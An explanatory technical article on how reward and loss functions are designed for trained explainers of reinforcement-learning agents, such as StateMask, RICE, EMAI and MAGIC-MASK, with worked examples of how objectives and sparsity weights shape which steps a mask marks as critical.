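# Reward and loss design for trained explainers of reinforcement-learning agents

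## What a trained explainer is and what its objective has to balance

A trained explainer is a machine-learning model that learns to explain the behaviour of a reinforcement-learning agent. The agent is a program that learned by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward, for instance when playing a video game or controlling a robot. It usually stores what it learned in a deep neural network, and nobody can tell why the agent chose an action by reading the numbers in that network.

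The explainer has its own training, in which a formula scores its explanations and the training procedure adjusts the explainer to improve the scores. Researchers call the formula a reward if training raises its value and a loss if training lowers it; "objective" covers both. The explainer gets better at whatever the formula measures, but no known formula directly measures whether an explanation is true.

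The wider field of explainable reinforcement learning has no agreed way of classifying its methods. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers and classifies them by what they explain (an agent's overall behavior, one stretch of it, or a single action) and how they explain it. Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, group methods by level (features of the agent's input, states within an episode, training data, or the model as a whole). *SPOTting the Future* (2026) still uses that grouping. Trained explainers fall into several of these categories because the term describes how an explanation is produced, not what it explains. In Saulières's terms they are post-hoc, because they come after the agent has finished learning.

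### Reinforcement learning in one game

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth. Under the rules in *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the side that misses the ball gets a reward of −1, the other side gets +1, and the game ends when one side reaches 21 points. Researchers describe such a game as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states (where the ball and paddles are and how they are moving), a set of actions (up, down, stay), a rule giving the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. The agent may not see the full state. A single screenshot of Pong does not show which way the ball is travelling, so agents commonly receive the last four frames as their observation.

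A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The return is the total reward that the agent collects over an episode, here one game. Most methods shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the expected return of a policy is

η(π) = E[ R(s₀,a₀) + γR(s₁,a₁) + γ²R(s₂,a₂) + … ].

With γ at 0.99, a point won a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point won immediately.

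The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state onward if the agent follows its policy. The action-value, Q(s,a), is the expected return if the agent first takes action a and then follows its policy, and the advantage is Q(s,a) − V(s). Suppose the ball is about to reach the agent's paddle, "up" has an action-value of 0.8 and "down" has one of −0.6, and the policy picks "up" nine times in ten. The state's value is then 0.66, the advantage of "up" is 0.14, and the advantage of "down" is −1.26. If the ball were moving away from the agent, both advantages would be close to zero because the agent would have time to correct a wrong move.

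### Why train a second model

The target agent (the trained agent being explained) keeps its policy fixed while the explainer learns. Often the person who wants the explanation cannot inspect the agent's internals. *StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) requires only the agent's observations and the ability to query it for actions, not access to its network or value function. An explainer trained this way also works on agents that can be reached only through an interface.

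The other advantage of a trained explainer is that it can be reused. Some earlier methods fit a new statistical model to every episode, which is slow when there are many episodes or long ones. A trained explainer is trained once and can then explain a new state in a single pass, although its explanations may be less good for new states than for those seen in training. The explainer is also usually a neural network itself, so a reader who distrusts the agent because it is opaque must now rely on a second opaque model.

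### Four kinds of output

A time-step mask marks each step of an episode as critical or not. It implies that the agent could have acted at random at the unmarked steps and still collected about the same return. In Pong, the steps just before the agent has to hit the ball would be marked, and those just after it hits the ball would be unmarked. The mask doesn't explain why the agent moved as it did.

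Input masks mark the parts of a single observation that matter for the agent's action, such as the pixels around the ball, and imply that the action would stay the same if everything else changed. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, point out that reading such a mask as an account of reasoning also assumes that different parts of the input contribute independently. This assumption fails for an agent that compares the heights of two objects, because the effect of each height on its action depends on the other.

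A surrogate policy is a simpler policy trained to imitate the agent and offered as its explanation. Saulières counts 34 papers that use surrogate policies, half of them with decision trees, where a reader can follow yes-or-no tests to an action. Offering a surrogate as an explanation is a broad claim, since it covers the agent's choices in every state where the two policies are supposed to match.

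Of the four, text can express the most, including goals and reasons, but it is the hardest to constrain. Jacovi and Goldberg note that a generator trained to imitate human-written explanations will tend to produce text that convinces readers but is not guaranteed to match the model. Later designs reward text from which a reader can work out the agent's action.

### The general objective

Most objectives for these outputs fit one template:

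score = match − w₁ × (amount marked) + w₂ × (readability).

The match term keeps the explanation faithful to the agent. For a time-step mask, this term is usually return preservation, which requires expected return to stay the same when the agent acts at random at the unmarked steps. For other outputs, it is usually agreement with the agent's actions. The sparsity term, −w₁ × (amount marked), penalizes marking many things as important. The readability term covers properties that make the result usable by a person, such as the length of a text or the depth of a tree. Many objectives omit one of these terms. The weights w₁ and w₂ set the trade-off between the terms, which are in different units.

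A match term without the others has a useless optimum. A mask that marks every step as critical never disturbs the agent, so it preserves the return perfectly but gives the reader no information. An invented example shows how the weight w₁ determines which explanation scores best. Suppose a Pong agent wins by 15 points on average, a random player loses by 21, and there are five masks to choose from. Ignoring readability and discounting, let each mask's score be −(points lost) − w₁ × (share of steps marked).

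| Share of steps marked critical | Points lost when the agent acts at random elsewhere | Values of w₁ at which this mask scores best |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | below 0.33 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.33 to 6 |
| 25% | 1.3 | none |
| 10% | 2 | 6 to 340 |
| 0% | 36 | above 340 |

All five masks describe the same agent, but the choice of w₁ determines whether a reader is told that two in five steps matter, one in ten, or none.

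### Weights and constraints

No weight makes the 25% mask in the table the best choice. A constraint would select it if we minimised the loss of return among masks that mark at most a quarter of the steps, because its loss is 0.7 points smaller than the 10% mask's. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue more generally that a weight sets a trade-off between two quantities, whereas a constraint sets the level that one of them must reach. Where the curve of possible trade-offs is non-convex, as it is at the 25% mask, no fixed weight gives the constrained solution. They prove this for the problem of minimising cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, with x between 0 and π/2. The correct answer is arcsin ε, but every fixed weight gives an end of the interval, with the two ends tied at weight 1.

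Tuning fixed weights also takes a lot of compute. Ramirez and colleagues report a replication that aimed to remove half of a neural network's parameters. A search over weights took seven full training runs to get within a percentage point of that target, while a constrained method can do the same in one. Their example of a constrained method replaces the fixed weight with a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that rises during training while the constraint is violated and falls when the constraint is more than met.

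They accept that a weighted term may suit a soft preference better than a constraint does, and a constraint that holds on the training data can still fail on new data. Sparsity in an explanation is arguably such a preference, since nobody needs exactly a quarter of the steps. Preserving the return looks more like a requirement, because a mask that fails to do so is wrong about which steps are unimportant. In practice the two forms get mixed. The derivation of StateMask starts from a constraint that the explainer randomise at least a set share of the agent's actions, but the formula Cheng and colleagues finally train on replaces that constraint with a weighted term.

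### Why explainers often learn by policy gradient

Neural networks normally learn by gradient descent, which calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would change the score, then moves every parameter a little in the direction that improves it. This works for a surrogate policy: the agent is queried in many states, its actions are recorded, and the surrogate is trained to predict them.

A time-step mask is hard to train with gradients for two reasons. First, the explainer outputs a probability that a step is unimportant and then samples a yes or no, so a tiny change in a parameter either leaves the sampled answer unchanged or flips it. Second, the effect of that answer depends on the rest of the game, and the game program supplies no derivatives. Text explanations share the first problem, because each word is a discrete choice and the text is scored only when complete.

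Policy-gradient methods go around both obstacles by treating the explainer as a reinforcement-learning agent in its own right. Its states are the states that the target agent meets, its actions are the marks it makes, its reward comes from the objective, and the target agent becomes part of the environment. The usual estimate of the gradient, as *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives it, is the average over sampled steps of

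∇ log π(a|s) × Â,

where π is now the explainer's policy and Â an estimate of the advantage of the choice it made. The first factor needs only the explainer's own probabilities. The second comes from playing the game and looking at the outcome. Choices that turned out better than expected become more probable, and nobody has to differentiate the game or the target agent.

The estimates are noisy, and a large step on a noisy estimate can wreck a policy that was working. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced, limits the damage. It looks at the ratio r between the new and the old probability of a sampled choice and maximises the average of

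min( r × Â, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Â ),

where "clip" holds r inside the stated range. Take ε = 0.2 and a choice that had probability 0.5 and turned out well. Raising its probability to 0.6 improves the objective, and raising it further in the same update brings nothing more. A second learned function, which estimates the value of each state, normally supplies the advantages, as *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes. The method handles discrete and continuous actions alike. Clipping makes training steadier and has no bearing on whether the objective was a good one.

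### Agreement, fidelity, faithfulness and plausibility

Agreement is the match between what an explanation implies and the actions or return of the target agent. A fidelity score is a number from some behavioural test of an explanation. These tests differ, so two papers can both report high fidelity after measuring different things. Jacovi and Goldberg describe fidelity as how accurately an explanation that can itself make decisions mimics the model's decisions. The survey by Cheng and colleagues describes a score based on how much the agent's performance drops after someone disturbs a fixed number of the features or steps that the explanation marks as critical.

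Faithfulness is the match between an explanation and the process that produced the agent's actions. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to people. Cheng and colleagues treat "fidelity and faithfulness" as a single metric. Inferring faithfulness from matching predictions requires the assumption, stated by Jacovi and Goldberg, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as something researchers can assess only through proxies, each with its own assumptions, because nobody can observe the decision process directly.

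An explanation can look right to a person without showing what the agent depends on, as happened in Pong. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained ordinary deep agents on the game and mapped the pixels that mattered for their actions. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as a person would hope. The researchers also trained agents whose decisions end in a readable decision tree. In the state they inspected, the tree compared the height of the agent's paddle with that of its opponent's and largely ignored the ball. The game's built-in opponent follows the ball so closely that the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle correlate above 99%. When the researchers made the opponent invisible but left it playing, both kinds of agent fell to about the level of random play.

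The explanation "the agent moves its paddle to the height of the ball" is highly plausible. It should also agree with nearly all of the agent's actions in ordinary games, and so score high for fidelity on any test of mimicry. If the agent in fact tracks the opponent's paddle, the explanation is unfaithful, but a score computed on ordinary games would barely distinguish it from the true one. The pixel maps did include the opponent's paddle, but they were too coarse to show what the agent used it for.

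Hiding the paddle also makes the image unfamiliar, which could by itself explain some of the collapse. But in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) report that the agents' scores also drop when the opponent stays visible but stands still after returning the ball. They then tested agents and people on altered versions of 15 Atari games, most of them easier than the originals. People improved on 13 of the 15, while the most robust of the standard deep agents lost more than half of its performance on 10.

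## Return preservation: learning which steps can be randomised

StateMask finds a time-step mask by testing at which steps random actions leave the return unchanged. Later methods keep that procedure but change the objective, which can determine whether an agent's mistakes are identified as important.

### How the mask net blinds an agent

Cheng and colleagues call their explainer a mask net. At every step, it receives the same state as the target agent and outputs 0 or 1. An output of 0 keeps the agent's action, while an output of 1 replaces it with a random one. After training, a state's importance is the probability that the mask net outputs 0 in that state.

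StateMask draws the random action uniformly from the actions that the agent did not choose. With many actions this detail hardly matters, but with two the replacement is always the other action. In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, so a step counts as unimportant only if the opposite push does no lasting harm. The mask marks steps as critical when the pole leans far over and as less important when it is nearly upright.

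Training minimises the absolute gap

| η(masked) − η(target) |,

where η(masked) is the expected return with the mask net switched on and η(target) is the agent's normal expected return. The second term is a constant, which Cheng and colleagues estimate beforehand by letting the agent play 500 games. They also keep the policies of any other players fixed, so the gap depends only on the mask net. In turn-based games, where an opponent may make the last move, they credit the final result to the target agent. The procedure needs a simulator, since random actions are too dangerous in a real car.

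A small gap means that the blinded steps had little effect on the return, but this may be due to the game rather than the agent. In StarCraft II, a strategy game about building armies, the mask labels the closing steps of a won game as unimportant because by then the agent's units would attack and destroy the remaining buildings without orders.

Blinding nothing gives a gap of zero, so the objective also needs a term, with weight w, that rewards blinding.

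### Keeping the gap from growing

The absolute value makes this objective awkward to train on. An obvious method, which compares the two returns before each update and then raises or lowers the masked agent's return towards the target agent's, can overshoot repeatedly. For example, if the target agent's return is 10, the masked agent's is 9.5, and each update moves the masked agent's return by 1.2, that return can alternate between 10.7 and 9.5 without ever closing the gap.

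Cheng and colleagues limit how far one update may go. If η(old) and η(new) are the masked returns before and after the update, the gap cannot grow as long as

η(old) ≤ η(new) ≤ 2η(target) − η(old).

The upper limit is as far above the target agent's return as the old masked return was below it. If the old masked return was 9.5, the new one must lie between 9.5 and 10.5, which rules out the jump to 10.7.

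Nobody knows η(new) before making the update. The training procedure can only compute an estimate, L, from games played with the old mask. A result from trust region policy optimisation, the forerunner of PPO, says that this estimate is wrong by at most C × KL. Here C is a constant, and KL is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence in any state between the old and new mask nets, a measure of how much their output probabilities differ. Allowing for that error gives two conditions on L:

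L ≥ η(old) + C × KL

L + C × KL ≤ 2η(target) − η(old).

If the error in the example is at most 0.1, L must lie between 9.6 and 10.4. An update that meets both conditions cannot widen the gap.

The guarantee doesn't cover a masked agent that already earns a higher return than the target agent. If their returns are 10.5 and 10, for example, the conditions require the new return to be at least 10.5 and at most 9.5, which is impossible. A masked agent can do better when the target agent plays badly enough for random actions to improve its return.

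### The training rule

To apply these conditions, Cheng and colleagues raise L as far as they can while keeping it under a ceiling of 2η(target) − η(old) − δ, where δ is a small margin. A Lagrange multiplier λ, which starts at 0, enforces the ceiling. Each round of training then makes two updates. The first changes the mask net to maximise the average of

sgn(1 − λ) × min( r × Â, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Â ) + w × P(blind).

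The middle part is the PPO objective, applied to the mask net's choices between 0 and 1. P(blind) is the probability of blinding the agent, and sgn is +1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones. The second update changes λ, without letting it fall below 0, so as to reduce

λ × (2η(target) − η(old) − δ − L).

The bracket is how far L is below the ceiling. While L is below the ceiling, λ stays at or near 0 and the mask net learns to raise the masked return. When L exceeds the ceiling, the bracket becomes negative and λ grows. Once λ passes 1, the sign in the first formula flips and the mask net learns to lower the masked return.

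After a small update, L is close to η(old), so the bracket is roughly 2(η(target) − η(old)) − δ. λ is in effect a running total of how far the masked return has been above the target agent's, and training changes direction only when that total is large enough. Training should be steadier this way than if it changed direction at every crossing.

The proof assumes the two conditions, but the practical rule departs from them. It replaces the limit on KL with PPO's clipping and uses only the sign of 1 − λ. When λ is above 1, this puts a minus sign outside the clipped expression, which undoes the clipping. For example, if ε = 0.2 and a choice has a positive advantage, the formula keeps rewarding a lower probability for that choice even below 80% of the old value, where ordinary PPO would stop. The evidence that the gap shrinks in practice is therefore empirical. Cheng and colleagues plot the gap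 during training for all ten of their games and report that it falls steadily until it levels off.

### Return errors in ten games

After training, Cheng and colleagues ran each masked agent for 500 games and compared its average discounted return with the unmasked agent's. They repeated the experiment three times.

| Game | Target agent's return | Gap as a share of that return |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 99.34 | 0.00% |
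| StarCraft II | 0.11 | 0.40% |
| Pong | 0.20 | 0.89% |
| Connect 4 | 0.91 | 2.09% |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass (simulated robots) | −0.13 | 2.58% |
| Pendulum | −144.16 | 5.56% |
| Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.76 | 6.43% |
| Kick-And-Defend (simulated robots) | 0.13 | 7.78% |
| Breakthrough (board game) | 0.98 | 11.02% |
| DouDizhu (card game) | 0.40 | 14.98% |

The mean gap is 5.17%. The percentages are hard to compare between games because they depend on where zero falls on the reward scale. The reward in Breakthrough is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, so its 11% gap is about 0.11 points, or roughly five extra losses in a hundred games if we ignore discounting. The 7.78% gap in Kick-And-Defend is only about 0.01 points, because the agent's discounted return is only 0.13.

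Discounting also affects what counts as preserving the return. In this version of Pong, an episode ends after one point. The agent's average reward is 0.906, but a discount factor of 0.99 reduces its return to 0.20 because a point takes many steps to win. A mask that delayed every win by ten steps would lower the return by nearly 10%, even if the agent won just as many points. In CartPole, late failures barely change the return. The agent gets the maximum return for a 500-step episode, and letting the pole fall at step 450 would lower that return by only about 0.4%.

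The errors are absolute, so they don't show whether blinding made an agent better or worse. Blinding can only hurt a nearly perfect agent, but it may help a weaker one.

### RICE: maximising the masked return

Several of the same researchers dropped the absolute value in *RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024). They set out to improve agents whose training had stalled by restarting them from critical states, and wanted a simpler way to find those states. Their explainer maximises the masked agent's return plus a bonus, with weight α, for every blinded step. Ordinary PPO can optimise this objective without λ or an estimate of the target agent's return. Training the mask took 16.8% less time on average over eight tasks.

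The two objectives agree if blinding can never raise the return, because the gap is then η(target) − η(masked) and can shrink only if η(masked) rises. By the RICE theorem, η(masked) ≤ η(target) if the average advantage of a random action is zero or negative in every state, meaning that random actions are on average no better than the agent's own.

The proof uses a standard identity called the performance difference lemma:

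η(masked) − η(target) = E[ A(s,a) ] / (1 − γ).

A(s,a) is the advantage under the target agent's policy, averaged over the states that the masked agent visits and the actions it takes there. Where the mask keeps the agent's action, the average advantage is zero, because a state's value is defined as the average value of the agent's own actions there. Where the mask replaces the agent's action with a random one, the average advantage is that of a random action, which is zero or negative by assumption. The expression therefore cannot be positive.

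For the theorem to apply, the assumption must hold in every state. Cheng and colleagues call it reasonable because a trained agent should perform much better than an untrained one, but better performance over whole episodes doesn't guarantee that the assumption holds in each state. A strong chess player easily beats a random mover and still sometimes makes a move that is worse than the average legal move. The assumption must also hold in states that the agent reaches only after a random action, where it may have had little training.

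### An agent with one mistake

A hypothetical delivery robot shows what happens when the assumption fails. The robot makes three choices, each between two options, and gets a reward of 1 if it arrives on time. At a junction it takes the correct turn; the other turn would make the delivery fail. It then passes a pillar on the left, though the right would work equally well. Finally, it takes a busy corridor and arrives on time in 40% of runs, whereas a quiet corridor would have raised this to 90%. The table uses a bonus of 0.1 per blinded step and no discounting.

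| Steps blinded | Return | Score when maximising the return | Score when minimising the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Pillar | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Corridor | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| Pillar and corridor | 0.9 | 1.1 | −0.3 |
| All three | 0 | 0.3 | −0.1 |

Maximising the return favours blinding the pillar and the corridor, which leaves only the junction marked as critical. A reader would conclude that the choice of corridor doesn't matter, although that choice is the robot's one mistake and loses it half of its deliveries. Minimising the gap favours blinding the pillar alone, because blinding the corridor would raise the return by 0.5 and the absolute value penalises a gain as heavily as an equal loss.

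A random choice of corridor succeeds in 65% of runs, against 40% for the robot's own choice, so the RICE assumption fails at this step. The assumption can still hold when the robot makes a mistake. If there were also three dead-end corridors, a random choice would succeed in only 26% of runs. Taking the busy corridor would still be a mistake, but it would beat a random choice, so both objectives would mark the step as critical.

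This may be what happened in a driving example from RICE. The agent's car cut across two lanes and hit another car. The mask marked the lane change as the critical step, even though training had maximised the return. Steering and braking randomly at that moment would presumably have been no better on average.

Cheng and colleagues had already tried maximising the return in 2023. In the supplement to StateMask, they compared this objective, which they called PPOMask, with the absolute gap on four weak agents. For Pong, Connect 4 and Breakthrough they used agents from halfway through training, and for Kick-And-Defend the least successful of three available kickers. PPOMask changed the return more in every game: by 3.86% against 2.57% in Pong, 7.53% against 5.34% in Kick-And-Defend, 5.77% against 3.05% in Connect 4, and 28.57% against 12.89% in Breakthrough. They say this is because its masked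 agents played better than the originals. PPOMask also had lower fidelity scores, which they attribute to it masking the steps where the agent went wrong.

StateMask's lead on the gap measure is expected, since it is trained to keep that gap small. The improvement in the masked agents is more informative. Under the RICE theorem's assumption, masking cannot improve an agent, so the assumption must have failed for any agent that really did improve. The Breakthrough result is the hardest to attribute to chance, since its standard deviation over three repetitions was only 2.44 percentage points.

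RICE had fidelity scores similar to StateMask's on all eight of its tasks, even though it was meant for agents with room to improve. This may be because half of these tasks involve simulated robots with continuous controls. Applying random forces to a robot's joints usually works badly, so even a mediocre agent may do better than random in almost every state. In Breakthrough or Connect 4, by contrast, a player chooses among a few moves, and a blunder can easily be worse than the average move.

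Someone looking for an agent's mistakes has good reason to prefer the absolute gap to the maximised return, but the absolute gap can hide mistakes too.

### Steps that cancel

Suppose an agent scores 10 points. Randomising its action at one step lowers the score by 4 points, and randomising it at another raises the score by 4. Randomising both leaves the return at 10, so the gap from the original return is zero and the mask receives a bonus for both steps, although each alone changes the return by 40%. Cheng and colleagues concede that StateMask may fail to identify important steps whose effects offset each other within an episode.

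The effects do not have to be equal, because the mask net can blind a step with any probability. In the delivery example, it could always blind the pillar and the corridor, and blind the junction in five runs out of nine. The robot would then take the correct turn in four runs out of nine and arrive on time in 90% of those, giving the same return as without a mask, 0.4. This mask blinds 2.56 steps on average and scores 0.26 under the absolute gap, compared with 0.1 for blinding the pillar alone.

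The mask that blinds the agent only at the pillar therefore scores best only among masks that treat each step the same way in every run. The higher-scoring mask gives the corridor an importance of zero, as maximising the return did, and gives the junction only 0.44. Training may not find this mask, since Cheng and colleagues claim only that StateMask reaches a local optimum.

Gains and losses can also cancel out between episodes. If an agent moves first in half of its games, and always wins when it moves first and loses when it moves second, a mask that reversed every result would leave the agent's average return unchanged.

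None of this can happen under the RICE assumption, because randomising a step would never raise the return. One can look for cancelling steps by randomising one step at a time. The robot's return falls to 0 when only the junction is randomised and rises to 0.9 when only the corridor is.

### Steps that can replace each other

Testing steps one at a time does not help when either of two steps is enough. For example, an agent needs one key to open a door, and it picks up a key in each of two rooms on the way. The return is 1 if the door opens, and an agent blinded in a room fails to pick up the key there. Blinding the agent in either room alone leaves the return at 1, so the test does not show that the agent needs one of the keys.

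| Steps blinded | Return | Score when maximising the return | Score when minimising the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| First key | 1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Second key | 1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Both keys | 0 | 0.2 | −0.8 |

Under either objective, the best mask randomises the step for one key and keeps the step for the other, and it scores equally well whichever key it keeps. Random initialisation, or some small asymmetry in the game, decides which key the mask marks as critical. Randomising one step at a time would make both keys look unimportant.

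The mask is correct as a whole, because the agent can act at random in one room as long as it picks up the key in the other. But a reader who interprets each mark separately would conclude that the agent depends on one key and has no use for the other. The same problem should arise in Pong whenever the paddle has more time than it needs. If the agent has twenty frames for a movement that takes ten, many different sets of frames would be enough.

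Training several masks from different random starts could reveal the alternatives, but only if the comparison is of which keys they mark, since masks that mark different keys have the same score.

### Masks for teams of agents

Replaceable agents cause a similar problem in teams. In a game with several agents, StateMask trains a separate mask for each one while the others follow their normal policies. Suppose two guards protect a building and either can stop an intruder alone. The first guard can act at random without affecting the result, because the second would still stop the intruder, and vice versa. The two masks would therefore label both guards as unimportant, but if both act at random, the intruder gets in.

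In *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) train the masks together. Their method, EMAI, keeps the target agents' policies fixed and gives each target agent a masking agent that decides at every step whether to randomise the target agent's action. The objective is again the absolute gap in expected reward, now for the whole team, with a bonus β for every agent masked. The trained masks show which agents matter at each step, whereas StateMask shows which steps matter for one agent. Chen and colleagues report fidelity 11% to 118% higher than three other methods in seven multi-agent tasks.

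Joint training makes it possible to blind one guard and leave the other sighted. If stopping the intruder gives a return of 1 and each blinded guard adds a bonus of 0.1, the total is 1 with neither guard blinded, 1.1 with either one blinded, and 0.2 with both blinded, because the intruder then gets through.

EMAI may still have difficulty with this case because of how it combines the masking agents' value estimates. Each masking agent estimates the value of its own choices, and a central network combines these estimates into a value for the team. Chen and colleagues require the network's weights to be non-negative, so that each masking agent can pick its own best choice and the team still gets the best combination. This means that if a masking agent values one choice above another, the team value can never rank them the other way round. But blinding the first guard adds 0.1 if the second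 is on duty and subtracts 0.9 if the second is blinded. No network with non-negative weights can represent both effects for the same situation. Chen and colleagues note that the values could be combined in other ways.

MAGIC-MASK changes more than the number of agents. Maliha and Hougen (2025), in *MAGIC-MASK*, give each agent a mask network with an output m between 0 and 1. The agent follows its policy when m is above 0.5 and acts at random otherwise. Their stated aim is to minimise

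E[ | R(target) − R(masked) | ],

where R is the total reward in an episode. Here the absolute value is inside the average, so a gain in one episode can no longer offset a loss in another. On the other hand, ordinary luck now counts as a deviation. If an agent wins half of its games by chance, two independent games differ in their result half of the time even when the mask blinds nothing.

Maliha and Hougen do not train on this formula directly, because the mask's yes-or-no decisions are not differentiable. They replace it with a loss equal to the squared difference between the average mask output and 0.5. The loss doesn't contain the reward. A network that always outputs 0.5 has a loss of zero and randomises every action.

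Other terms must therefore identify the critical steps. The published algorithm adds a "reward preservation" term without giving its formula. An appendix gives the full objective as

E[R] + λ₁ × (average m − 0.5)² + λ₂ × L(fidelity),

but does not define the fidelity term. Maximising this sum with a positive λ₁ would push the average mask output away from 0.5, and minimising it would lower the reward, so λ₁ has to be negative for the formula to work as described.

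MAGIC-MASK trains the agents' policies at the same time as the masks, so it has no fixed target agent. Its final-reward results therefore compare differently trained agents and do not test whether a mask preserves the return of an existing agent. Maliha and Hougen report a final reward of 22.5 in Pong, against 19.8 for StateMask. The 22.5 is above the maximum of 21 in standard Pong scoring, and they do not describe a different scale.

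They also randomised the steps that each method had marked as critical. In Pong, the reward fell by 15.1% for MAGIC-MASK and 12.4% for StateMask. They say a larger drop means a better explanation, but describe MAGIC-MASK's drop as the smallest of all the methods when it is the largest. It is also unclear which steps they count as critical. In the training algorithm, critical states are those with an output of 0.5 or less, where the agent acts at random, but in an appendix they are those with an output above 0.5.

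## Sparsity terms and the weights that empty an explanation

StateMask and RICE add a reward for blinding the agent because a trivial mask that never blinds it would otherwise preserve the return perfectly. If this reward is too large, the best mask blinds the agent at every step, and the explanation marks none of its actions as important.

### From a minimum share to a price

In the derivation of StateMask, Cheng and colleagues exclude the trivial mask with a constraint on the share of blinded steps, which must be at least c on average over all states:

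E[blind] ≥ c.

A standard result about constrained optimisation lets them replace this constraint with a term ξ × E[blind], where ξ is the multiplier at which the solution meets the constraint. The mask net then maximises

(1 − λ) × L + ξ × E[blind],

where L is the estimated return of the masked agent and λ is the multiplier that keeps that return from overshooting. As long as λ is below 1, dividing by 1 − λ gives L a coefficient of 1 and blinding a weight of

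w = ξ / (1 − λ).

According to this formula, w should change during training. If ξ is 0.001, then w is 0.001 when λ is 0, 0.01 when λ is 0.9, and 0.1 when λ is 0.99. In practice, Cheng and colleagues fix one value of w for each game and find out afterwards how many steps the mask blinds.

RICE uses a price from the start, in the form of its bonus α for every blinded step.

### When the bonus exceeds the loss

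Suppose that there is no discounting and that losses add up, so that randomising step i lowers the expected return by dᵢ whatever happens at the other steps. The score of a mask under the RICE objective is then

η(target) + the sum of (α − dᵢ) over all blinded steps.

Blinding step i adds α − dᵢ to the score, where dᵢ is the expected loss from randomising at that step, so the best mask blinds exactly the steps where α exceeds dᵢ.

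For example, an agent might act for ten steps. Randomising one of them lowers its return by 0.80, randomising any one of five others lowers it by 0.02, and randomising any of the remaining four doesn't change it.

| α | Steps blinded | Steps marked critical | Return lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 9 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0.90 |

The best mask changes only when α passes 0.02 or 0.80, so any value in that fortyfold range gives the same mask.

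The mask for α = 0.05 is arguably the most useful of the three because it picks out the one step that decides most of the return. But it also labels as unimportant five steps that together add 0.10 to the return. The bonus limits the loss at each blinded step but not the total. If an episode had a thousand steps and blinding each one lowered the return by 0.02, the same bonus would lead the explainer to blind them all, lowering the return by 20 points.

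StateMask's w is also a threshold. While λ is below 1, training makes blinding more likely wherever w exceeds the expected loss of return from a random action. While λ is above 1, the return term changes sign, and training makes blinding more likely wherever a random action lowers the expected return, regardless of w.

The same rule appears in work on agents that are penalized for acting. In *Timing is Everything* (2022), one policy proposes an action and another decides whether to carry it out. The second policy blocks actions that would raise the expected return by less than the penalty. Subtracting α from the reward at each step with an action is equivalent to adding α at each step without one, as long as all episodes have the same length.

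If episodes can vary in length, RICE's bonus also rewards delay. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for reaching a door, and a mask makes it wander at random in a safe corridor for 200 steps first. With α at 0.01 and no discounting, the wandering earns 2 points, more than the door. A discount factor of 0.99 limits the bonuses from even an endless episode to a total value of 100α at the start.

### Importance scores that do not grade importance

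The threshold rule has several consequences for what a reader can learn from a mask. These follow from the objective, but Cheng and colleagues do not report them.

The best mask can be all-or-nothing. If the mask blinds step i with probability p, that step adds p × (α − dᵢ) to the score. This is linear in p, so the best p is 1 when α is larger than dᵢ and 0 when it is smaller. At α = 0.01, the step with dᵢ = 0.80 and the five steps with dᵢ = 0.02 all get an importance of 1.

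StateMask and RICE still rank steps by these probabilities. The ranking may work because training stops before the probabilities reach 0 or 1. Gradient ascent initially changes each probability at a speed proportional to the difference between α and dᵢ. In the example, this difference is 0.79 for the step where a random action does the most harm and 0.01 for each of the other five, so the mask net would learn to keep that step long before it settles the others. However, the speed also depends on how often a state comes up in training, so a common state where a random action does little harm could rank above a rare state where it does a lot.

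For probabilities that reliably grade importance, the objective needs a term that is not linear in p. Many implementations of PPO offer an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for keeping its choices uncertain. If this bonus has weight τ, the best blinding probability is

p = 1 / (1 + exp((dᵢ − α) / τ)),

which falls smoothly as the loss grows. With α at 0.05 and τ at 0.1, the ten-step agent's importance scores would be 0.38 for the harmless steps, 0.43 for those that cost 0.02, and 0.999 for the one that costs 0.80. The published formulas for StateMask and RICE contain no such term.

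### Late steps and lost games

Discounting favours marking late steps as critical. The mask net gets its bonus immediately, but the loss from a random action may come much later and is discounted accordingly. Suppose two steps each decide 1 point at the end of a game, one 200 steps before the end and the other 10. With StateMask's discount factor of 0.99, their discounted losses are about 0.13 and 0.90. With a threshold of 0.5, the mask net would blind the early step and keep the late one, although the agent loses 1 point in either case.

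At the small weights Cheng and colleagues use, this matters only over long delays. With w at 0.001, their value for Connect 4, the threshold would hide a one-point loss only if the loss came almost 700 steps later. Connect 4 has at most 42 moves, and in their example the mask marks the agent's opening move as important.

Once a game is irrecoverably lost, the agent's remaining actions cannot lower the return, so any positive bonus for blinding actions leads the explainer to blind all of them. The resulting mask is correct about the return, but someone who wants to know how the agent behaves in a losing position learns nothing from it.

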